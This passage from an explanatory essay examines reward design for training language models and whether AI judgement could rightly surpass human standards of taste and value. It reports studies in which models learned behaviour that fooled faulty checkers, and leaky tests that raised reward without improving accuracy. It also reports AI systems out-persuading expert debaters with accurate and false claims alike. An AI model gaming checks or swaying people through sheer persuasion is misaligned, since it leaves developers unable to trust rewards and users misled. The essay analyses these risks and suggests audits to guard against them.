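independent judges. The correlation in that study was 0.39, so a hundred similar judges would be worth only about 2.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a different panel of ten was worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

### What training tolerates

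Training still works well when the scoring has random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs and randomly reversed some of the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed the results for all the answers to a problem at once. As with the randomly mistaken scorer described earlier, training still pushes the model towards right answers on average, as long as fewer than half the problems are affected.

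At 20% noise, performance stayed within a point of that achieved by training with clean tests, although the confidence interval allowed a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing results for individual answers seemed to do more harm, even at 10%. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, which they say doesn't model a checker's persistent blind spots.

Plesner and colleagues moved from artificial errors to real ones in their September 2026 paper, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. Real judges make both random and systematic errors, and the paper didn't test the two separately. It measured only how often each judge agreed with the expensive reference judges. On average, training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as the judge gave 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge they tried, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference judges. They picked Gemma after seeing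 the results, so a developer starting a new task might choose a worse judge.

Training with two judges that have the same agreement score can produce very different models. On the harder health questions, Gemma 4 26B and the small model Qwen3 8B both scored 0.76 out of 1 for agreement with the reference judges. The model trained with Gemma scored 0.34, while the one trained with Qwen3 8B scored 0.08, half its score before training. The researchers couldn't explain the drop, and they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. Their results are a good reason to save money on judges, but they don't show that training works despite a bias that the reference judges share.

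### Facts call for deeper checks

When the target is a fact, the main danger is a bias that raters share, and extra ratings do little to reduce it. A hundred three-minute ratings take five hours and give a very precise estimate of how convincing a result looks. One expert might instead use those five hours to rerun the experiment and check whether the result holds.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record alone can't show whether a fixed scorer accepts wrong answers. The same scorer could be used in two possible worlds, one where every answer it accepts is right and one where some are wrong. It would give the same rewards in both, so training would leave the same record of prompts, answers and rewards. An alarm that relies on this record would therefore go off equally often in both, however many more rewards the developer collects.

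A developer can tell the two worlds apart by checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In the paper's language-model experiment, correctness fell while the reward rose, and a correction based on such audits reversed the fall. The proof assumes that the scorer never rejects a right answer. It also rules out only a guarantee, so a developer who already knows what typical errors look like may still guess well.

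How much auditing a task needs depends on the checker's error. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty arithmetic checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one training step in ten was enough to rescue the runs that had levelled off early, but the runs that had collapsed needed it on every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker and learned to do the sums correctly as well.

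Auditing also has to continue as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that, without reference answers, caught 68% of weak models' wrong answers but only 17% of stronger models' wrong answers.

### Taste calls for better conditions of judgement

Each reader of a story has their own considered judgement, so the single target $t(y)$ becomes $t_i(y)$, and some of the variation that looked like noise reflects real differences between people. A developer can estimate how much of it is real by asking the same readers to rate the story again later. Suppose the variance between readers' ratings is 4, of which 1 comes from slips that show up on re-rating. The other 3 comes from lasting differences in taste. Averaging the ratings of a hundred readers removes both the slips and the differences in taste.

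Readers can share a bias here too. If they all skim the story on a phone between other jobs, they may all underrate a slow opening. No later event will reveal the mistake, so the developer can only improve the conditions and ask again. The money is therefore best spent on choosing suitable readers, giving them time, and recording who preferred what. A program can reject a story that copies a published one or runs to twice the requested length, but passing those checks doesn't make a story good.

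### Mistaking one kind for the other

Suppose a developer treats questions about herbal remedies as matters of personal preference and gives each user a separate reward. Users then reward answers that match what they already believe about whether a remedy works. Separate rewards are reasonable when two readers want different stories, but here two patients with the same illness get opposite claims, at least one of which is false. Both patients are pleased, so their approval doesn't reveal the error, just as approval didn't in the experiments on misled raters.

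The opposite mistake is to grade a matter of taste against an answer key. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) deliberately came close to this in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turning about 20,000 recorded preferences, some from creative and subjective tasks, into two-option questions. The model read a request and two answers, and earned a reward of 1 for picking the one marked as preferred in the data. Training on these questions alone made the model's own answers very short, so the researchers mixed in some ordinary training with a reward model. The combination beat training with the reward model alone by an average of 3.29 points on seven benchmarks.

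The method evidently teaches something useful, but its answer key only records preferences. If 60% of readers prefer one of two stories, a key based on the majority marks the other 40% as wrong. The researchers' sample question is which of two answers about the attacks of 11 September 2001 is better, so the key also covers questions of history. The consequences are worse for questions of values, because a key that marks "treat the sickest first" as correct presents the designer's choice as a fact. A model trained on it could learn to tell people who disagree that they are mistaken.

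Scoring taste on one scale can also narrow what a model writes. In the formula for an ideally trained model, an answer's probability grows with $e^{r/\beta}$. If three styles of story start out equally common and get average rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their shares become 67%, 24% and 9% when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is 0.05, they become 87%, 12% and 2%. A mild average preference has then sharply reduced two styles that many readers may like best.

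### Do models already write alike?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for such narrowing in more than 70 language models. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical answers.

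In the study's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Their answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers about time, but the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, so the answers didn't form just two groups. Time was also among the subjects with the least varied answers, out of the twelve they tried.

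Their more serious objection is to the comparison, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even when the ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20–32% still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

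Even if the remaining effect is real, rewards may not have caused it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of training data or train on text from each other's models, but they leave the question open. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made the answers more varied, so the models hadn't entirely lost the alternatives. To test whether rewards are responsible, someone would have to train some copies of a model with a single shared reward and others with separate rewards for different readers, then compare both groups with human writers.

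### A research-code change

Suppose a model has to repair the script that prepares data for an experiment. The reward is 0 if the change fails hidden tests, cannot reproduce a known result, or lets test questions into the training data. Otherwise it is 0.8, plus up to 0.2 for how readable the project's maintainers find the code. An engineer also reruns the experiment from scratch for a random sample of the changes that passed. If 5% of passing changes contain a serious flaw, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed change.

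This design is weakest where the tests have persistent gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that leaky tests in one training run raised the reward by 8.37 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems. Having a language model write more tests may not help, since 61.9% of the model-written repairs in another study were defective. Inspecting sample programs before training worked better. It predicted where the leaks would matter, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false passes. By checking a sample, the engineer can catch other gaps, but only if they recognise the flaw.

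### A reply to someone in distress

Suppose a user writes that their partner has left and they can't see the point of going on. Clinicians set the requirements that a reply must meet. It must recognise a possible risk of suicide, ask about it directly, give a correct local crisis contact, and contain nothing dangerous. If those requirements are met, clinicians and people who have been through similar crises compare whole conversations for warmth and respect. The user's immediate rating doesn't count towards the reward, because a person in despair may prefer a reply that agrees with them.

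Clinicians can write many such criteria. They wrote the rubrics and 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm for DistressBench, a test that Scale Labs announced in October 2026.

The criteria are still a proxy for whether the person was safer afterwards, which developers rarely learn. Follow-up messages can mislead developers, because the people a reply failed may be the least likely to respond. Suppose a model helps 90 people and harms 10, and 60% of those it helped answer a follow-up but only 20% of those it harmed do. The developer hears from 54 people the model helped and 2 it harmed, and sees a harm rate of under 4% instead of 10%. Clinicians therefore need to investigate known bad outcomes as well as count follow-up responses.

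### A short story

Story writing uses a separate reward for each of several groups of readers with different tastes, and the model learns which group it is writing for. The readers see ten of the model's stories together and compare them as wholes, without a checklist. Stories with the same central idea split one reward. For example, three such stories that would each have earned 0.9 get 0.3 each, so a story with a different idea that earns 0.6 scores higher than any of them.

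It is hard to decide what counts as the same idea. Two stories about a lighthouse keeper may have nothing else in common. A program that measured similarity would take few resources to run, but Schaeffer and colleagues' result suggests that it would often penalise stories with different ideas. Readers judge this better, though a model could still learn to vary surface details so that readers overlook a repeated plot.

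### A rule for allocating scarce treatment

One intensive-care bed is free. Patient A has a 20% chance of surviving without it and a 60% chance with it. Patient B has a 70% chance without it and a 95% chance with it. A doctor who treats the sickest first would give the bed to A, and one who favours the patient most likely to recover would give it to B.

The choice between these rules is a matter of values, so the model should earn nothing for choosing one that people like. A panel of patients, staff and other residents chooses the rule by vote. The model earns reward for predicting survival accurately and for applying the panel's rule correctly. If it gives a patient a 60% chance of survival and the patient survives, the penalty is $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$. If the patient dies, the penalty is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Over many patients, a model minimises this penalty by reporting its true estimates.

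This reward cannot correct for a badly chosen panel. The hospital decides whom to invite, and whoever drafts the options can leave one out or describe it unfavourably. If the model writes the briefing, it could influence the vote even though it does not decide the result. Publishing the options in advance, letting people challenge them, and repeating the vote after a year would reduce the risk, but the hospital would still have to defend its choice of panel as fair.

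### Could one general reward model learn the difference?

These designs require developers to sort tasks, or parts of tasks, in advance. They could instead train one large reward model on ratings of every kind and expect it to learn that a proof has to be valid and a poem has to move its readers. This is attractive because developers will misclassify some tasks, and a capable language model has already learned a lot about how proofs and poems differ.

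But knowing that proofs must be valid doesn't reveal which approved proofs were invalid. If the reward model learns to predict approval, the best prediction is $t + b$, so a more accurate model reproduces the raters' shared bias more closely. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of that sum more precise.

Existing reward models also appear to handle differences in taste badly. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each example in a set of answers to open-ended requests. Reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well where people's preferences differed, even when the answers were similar in overall quality.

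A single reward model could still handle these different tasks if its training data included audit results for factual claims and a record of which rater made each choice. The objection to a general reward model then applies only to one trained on approval ratings without this information. Developers can test a candidate on convincing wrong answers that audits have exposed, and on pairs of stories over which known readers disagree. If it gives the wrong answers lower scores and predicts each reader's choice, developers have little reason to build separate reward models.

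## Could an AI's judgement rightly surpass human standards of taste and value?

A reward model that predicted every reader's choice would only reproduce human taste. An AI system has gone beyond human judgement in the board game Go. In the second game of its March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a 37th move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game.

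AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then improved by playing against versions of itself, with winning as the reward. If the reward had been experts' immediate approval, training would have discouraged move 37. Winning one game doesn't prove that a particular move was good, but players can test the move by playing on from the same position many times, with the score deciding each game. No similar test could show that a poem was good if every suitable reader disliked it, or that a rule for allocating hospital beds was fair if everyone affected thought it unfair.

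### Prediction, application and replacement

Someone who says that an AI has better judgement than people may only mean that it predicts people's verdicts better than they can. A model might correctly predict which of two novels Olivia will prefer, neither of which she has read, when she would guess wrong. Models can't yet do this in every domain. On research proposals, the best model Baig and colleagues tested was well behind human researchers.

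A bolder claim is that the AI applies people's own standards better than they do. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, quotes an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it except in blatant cases. The women he knows recognise it more reliably, and Jones thinks he should take their word for it even when he can't follow their reasons. He would still be acting on his own standard, since he already wants to oppose sexism.

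The boldest claim is that an AI would be right to replace people's standards. Peter's friends would be doing this if he saw nothing wrong with sexism and they set out to change his mind. Whether each claim even makes sense depends on who or what sets the standard:

| What sets the standard | Predicting verdicts | Applying the standard | Replacing the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's present liking | Makes sense | There is nothing to apply beyond the liking | Makes no sense |
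| Qualified critics | Makes sense | Makes sense, since an AI could compare more works and notice more | Makes sense only if qualified critics would come to agree |
| The person's own better-informed judgement | Makes sense, but the verdict may be hypothetical | Makes sense | Makes sense only if the person would accept the change on reflection |
| Facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion | Makes sense | Makes sense | Makes sense, but nobody has an agreed way to check the result |

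Even if an AI applies a standard better than people do, the question remains whose standard it is. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a professional medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist scored the possible responses on four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and marked one response as right. MedEthEx then searched for a procedure that would explain all the verdicts. It needed a definitive answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could apply one ethicist's standard more consistently than the ethicist did.

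### Can criticism from an AI improve a standard?

Human standards have improved through criticism before. Many eighteenth-century Europeans who considered themselves decent accepted slavery. Abolitionists publicised conditions on the slave ships and argued that people who valued liberty had no good reason to deny it to the enslaved. In art, critics mocked the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874, but later audiences learned to enjoy the painters' work.

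An AI system could contribute criticism of this kind, for example by comparing thousands of a hospital's past decisions and showing that doctors treated similar patients differently, or by describing a case that nobody considered when writing the rules. The AI wouldn't need to begin with values that people find alien, because applying an old standard carefully can lead people to give up part of it. Much of the abolitionists' case started from principles their audience already held.

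One objection is that "better" means nothing if the people whose judgement sets the standard would never accept the change. If every suitable reader still finds an AI's favourite poem dull after years of rereading, the AI has at most a different taste and hasn't discovered that they are wrong.

Realists can reject this objection because they think everyone could be wrong about beauty or justice. But they still face the earlier objection about authority, since even a correct rule for the hospital's beds may be unfair to impose on patients who had no say.

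Both objections depend on whose acceptance counts. Slaveholders rejected the case for abolition, but the standards they defended also applied to the people they enslaved, who had never agreed to them. A critic can therefore be right to oppose a standard that the powerful accept. An AI developer using this precedent would have to show that the people worst affected by the old standard would welcome the new one.

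### Taking an AI's word for it

Suppose an AI system tells its user that eating meat is wrong and gives no reasons. Philosophers call such a statement pure moral testimony. Hills observes that people may happily take a friend's word that animals can suffer but find it odd to take the friend's word that eating them is wrong. Another philosopher, Sarah McGrath, calls this oddness a "datum". It needs explaining because trusting a reliable friend could give someone moral knowledge.

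Hills explains it by distinguishing knowledge from moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work out what to say about similar cases. Being told the answer doesn't give them these abilities, just as being told how to swim doesn't make someone a swimmer. Hills also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right has acted rightly, but the action lacks moral worth.

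Hills reports an objection from Julia Markovits, who compares moral advice with medicine. A patient who takes a drug on a doctor's word seems to act for a good reason, even without knowing how the drug works. Hills replies that the doctor has the expertise, not the patient, and that the same is true of moral advice. She accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to follow someone else's. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) goes further and argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony needn't improve anyone's understanding.

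*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead attributes the oddness of moral deference to the oddness of deferring to an epistemic peer, roughly someone no better placed to judge than oneself. On Hills's view, a user who simply obeys an AI lacks something valuable even if the AI never makes a mistake, whereas the peer explanation implies that the oddness should disappear once the AI is plainly the better judge. But AlphaGo showed that it was the better player by winning, and a moral adviser has no comparable way to show that its judgement is better.

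Deference is harder to defend in matters of beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the debate to Kant, who wrote that a hundred voices praising a poem can't force a man to agree if he doesn't find it beautiful. According to Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and can pass from one person to another only "within very narrow limits". Philosophers still dispute the principle, and Tooming (2026) calls even its interpretation highly contentious.

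Optimists about aesthetic testimony think a trustworthy person's word can justify believing a painting is beautiful. But even they accept that testimony may never supply the experience of its beauty, which is usually what a reader or viewer wants. So an AI that calls a poem great gives people a reason to read it, but repeating the verdict adds nothing if they have read the poem several times and still don't care for it.

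### Acting on what people would want

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a way to say what "better" could mean without assuming that moral facts exist independently of people. Roughly, a very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Under this proposal, an AI could overrule everyone's present standards while still following a standard based on human wishes.

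The proposal resembles Railton's appeal to a fully informed self. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) says a similar view, idealizing subjectivism, had been something like his best guess, but he raises problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity for it.

Indeterminacy arises because there are many ways to idealize a person. Someone who reads Tolstoy and then Nietzsche might end up with different values than if they had read them in the opposite order. Choosing the correct order seems to require a standard of value, but the idealized self was supposed to supply that standard, so the method becomes circular. The worry about passivity is that people would treat their values as something to discover, when part of the work is deciding what to care about. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate an imagined future self and have to create themselves,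 often in the present.

An AI that reported a person's extrapolated values would have to make many of these choices for them. Its report would also be a prediction nobody could check, because no one will live through centuries of ideal reflection. If people's idealized selves disagreed about the hospital beds as much as people do now, the method would give no answer where the hospital most needed one.

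### What ratings of moral advice measure

Researchers have mostly tested AI moral judgement by asking people to rate it. In an early study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by undergraduates and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the AI's apparent advantage to its style.

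A stronger comparison is with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, Danica Dillion and her colleagues had 900 people rate GPT-4o's and Appiah's advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but its ratings for nuance did not differ significantly from Appiah's.

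Some of those dilemmas may have appeared in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas published after the release of the GPT-4 version they tested. They showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Their raters included academics and clergy as well as business students and online workers. When people scored one piece of advice at a time, they found the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time:

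| Raters | Chose the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 59.6% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the online workers' preference was clearly greater than chance, and just 11 experts took part in this comparison. The models are several generations old, so newer ones may well do better. But higher scores would still show only that an AI can write advice people approve of, which is closest to the claim about prediction. Nobody checked whether the advice applied the readers' principles correctly, or whether those who followed it were glad they had.

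The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He doubts that crowd workers who glance at a dilemma are more reliable than Appiah, who has thought about it at length. Meincke and colleagues' use of an expert panel partly addresses this objection, though experts can also be hasty.

Consistency would be better evidence that an AI applies a standard well. But an early study, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), found that the chatbot's advice was inconsistent and still swayed users.

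### When writers prefer the machine's prose

For literary prose, a developer can at least ask people trained in the art. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI systems with writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages without knowing who had written them.

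At first, the AI systems worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on one author's complete works at a time, for 30 of the authors. The shares below for the prompted systems are conversions of the published odds ratios:

| Readers and question | Preferred the prompted AI | Preferred the fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | about 27% | 58% |
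| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | about 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | about 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | about 51% | 80% |

The trained writers' change of preference is striking because they had earlier rejected prose that general readers liked. They also agreed with one another fairly well about the quality of the fine-tuned passages (a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.12 for the general readers). This is good evidence that an AI can satisfy demanding judges over a page or so.

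It isn't a literary move 37, however, because the AI was imitating an existing author and competing with other imitators, not with Han Kang herself. It met a standard that human authors had already set. A 450-word passage also can't show whether a model can sustain a plot or avoid repeating itself across ten stories. The critic Celine Nguyen has judged whole stories. In an essay that Fitzgerald (2026) recommends in *Why We Like Things*, she says that even the newer Claude Opus 4.8 hasn't written a short story she enjoys more than those of Lydia Davis, though this is one reader's opinion.

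*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes interviews with 21 of the writers after they learned that they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. Some also changed their account of what matters in writing, putting less weight on the quality of the prose and more on the writer's process and intention.

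Readers who change their verdict after learning that a machine wrote the text may have a good reason. A reader may sincerely value a memoir partly because someone lived through the events in it, and would think less of the same words if nobody had. The blind verdict leaves out information that matters to that reader, though it is fairer for a reader who cares only about the sentences. The experiment can't show which reader is right, so training a model on blind ratings and then claiming that it has surpassed human taste assumes, without argument, that authorship doesn't matter.

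### Why later agreement proves little

If an AI argues for a new standard and people come to agree with it, their agreement is evidence that the standard is better only if people mostly accept good standards and reject bad ones. They may instead agree because the AI is persuasive. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers on the GPT-4 study, told Scientific American that a persuasive system can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good.

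*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current systems are. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems competed with human persuaders over text. The human persuaders in one experiment included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned bonuses for success. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6.

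Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. These experiments concerned policy and donations, and nobody has shown that AI can change people's taste in poetry as easily.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could barely tell when their partner was making more false claims.

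These findings make agreement weak evidence that a new standard is better. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{better} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{not better} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{not better})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{better})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{not better})}$$

Suppose a proposed standard has a 50% chance of being an improvement. If people left to think for themselves would accept 60% of improvements and 20% of other changes, their agreement raises the chance to 75%. If a persuasive AI increases those rates to 85% and 75%, agreement raises the chance only to 53%, so it is much weaker evidence that the standard is an improvement.

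Waiting helps somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A change of view that lasted much longer without further persuasion would be more impressive. But someone who talks to the same AI every day has no period without possible persuasion, so their steady agreement after a year could be due to its continued influence.

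Researchers could also randomly assign people to hear the AI argue for or against the new standard. If it persuades 48% of opponents when arguing for the standard and 46% of supporters when arguing against it, its success mostly reflects skill at persuasion. If the figures are 48% and 10%, something about the standard itself is probably helping, although the AI may have found one side easier to argue.

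### When would people be right to adopt the new standard?

If an AI system proposes a new rule for allocating a hospital's intensive-care beds, no later result can show that the values behind the rule are correct. The hospital therefore has to consider how people came to accept it. Patients and staff could reasonably ask the hospital to give reasons they can assess, seek their consent, leave room for continued disagreement, and keep a way to reverse the decision.

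Commentators couldn't explain Move 37 when AlphaGo played it, so it would have been rejected if reasons had been required. That didn't matter much, because the game produced a result. People have to judge the bed rule by its reasons, and Hills's account of understanding suggests a way to test whether they have grasped them. The hospital can ask panel members to apply the rule to new cases and defend it without the AI's help. If they can only repeat what the AI told them, they have deferred to it. Slower and shorter explanations, with time for a human critic to reply, would make it harder for the AI to win by the sheer volume of its arguments.

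Requiring stated reasons is less suitable for art. People often come to love a new kind of music without being able to say why, and repeated listening is a better basis for their verdict than an argument. The acquaintance principle supports letting them listen and decide, whether a person or an AI recommended the music.

Some changes can't be fully reversed, even if people were promised they could be. The hospital can restore its old rule but can't bring back a patient who died under the new one. Before adopting the new rule, it could run the rule on past cases and examine every decision that would have been different. Changes in taste can also be hard to reverse. If an AI's stories change what readers enjoy, the old novels will still be in the library, but readers may no longer want them, so being able to go back wouldn't protect those readers.

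Whether people consent depends on when they are asked. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 72.6% of participants who had seen no advice preferred to get it from a human expert, compared with 53.2% of those who saw both pieces of advice with their sources labelled and 46.3% of those who saw them without labels. The first group didn't know how good the advice was, while the other groups' answers could reflect its quality, its persuasiveness or both. The hospital should therefore ask people before they meet the AI what kinds of influence they would accept, then ask again about the rule itself. Although a reader can agree to let an AI reshape her own taste, a patient can't consent on behalf of other patients.

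Some scholars would avoid much of this difficulty by giving AI a smaller role. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports their view that AI should help people examine their assumptions and reason for themselves, without acting as a moral authority. This is a sensible default for personal advice, but a system that chooses which assumptions to question can still influence the answer.

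Continued disagreement protects against an error that everyone has picked up from the same adviser. If all the patients, doctors and panel members consult one AI, their unanimous support for its rule may reflect only the AI's opinion. The hospital could reserve places on the panel for people who formed their views without the AI, and pay someone to argue for the old rule.
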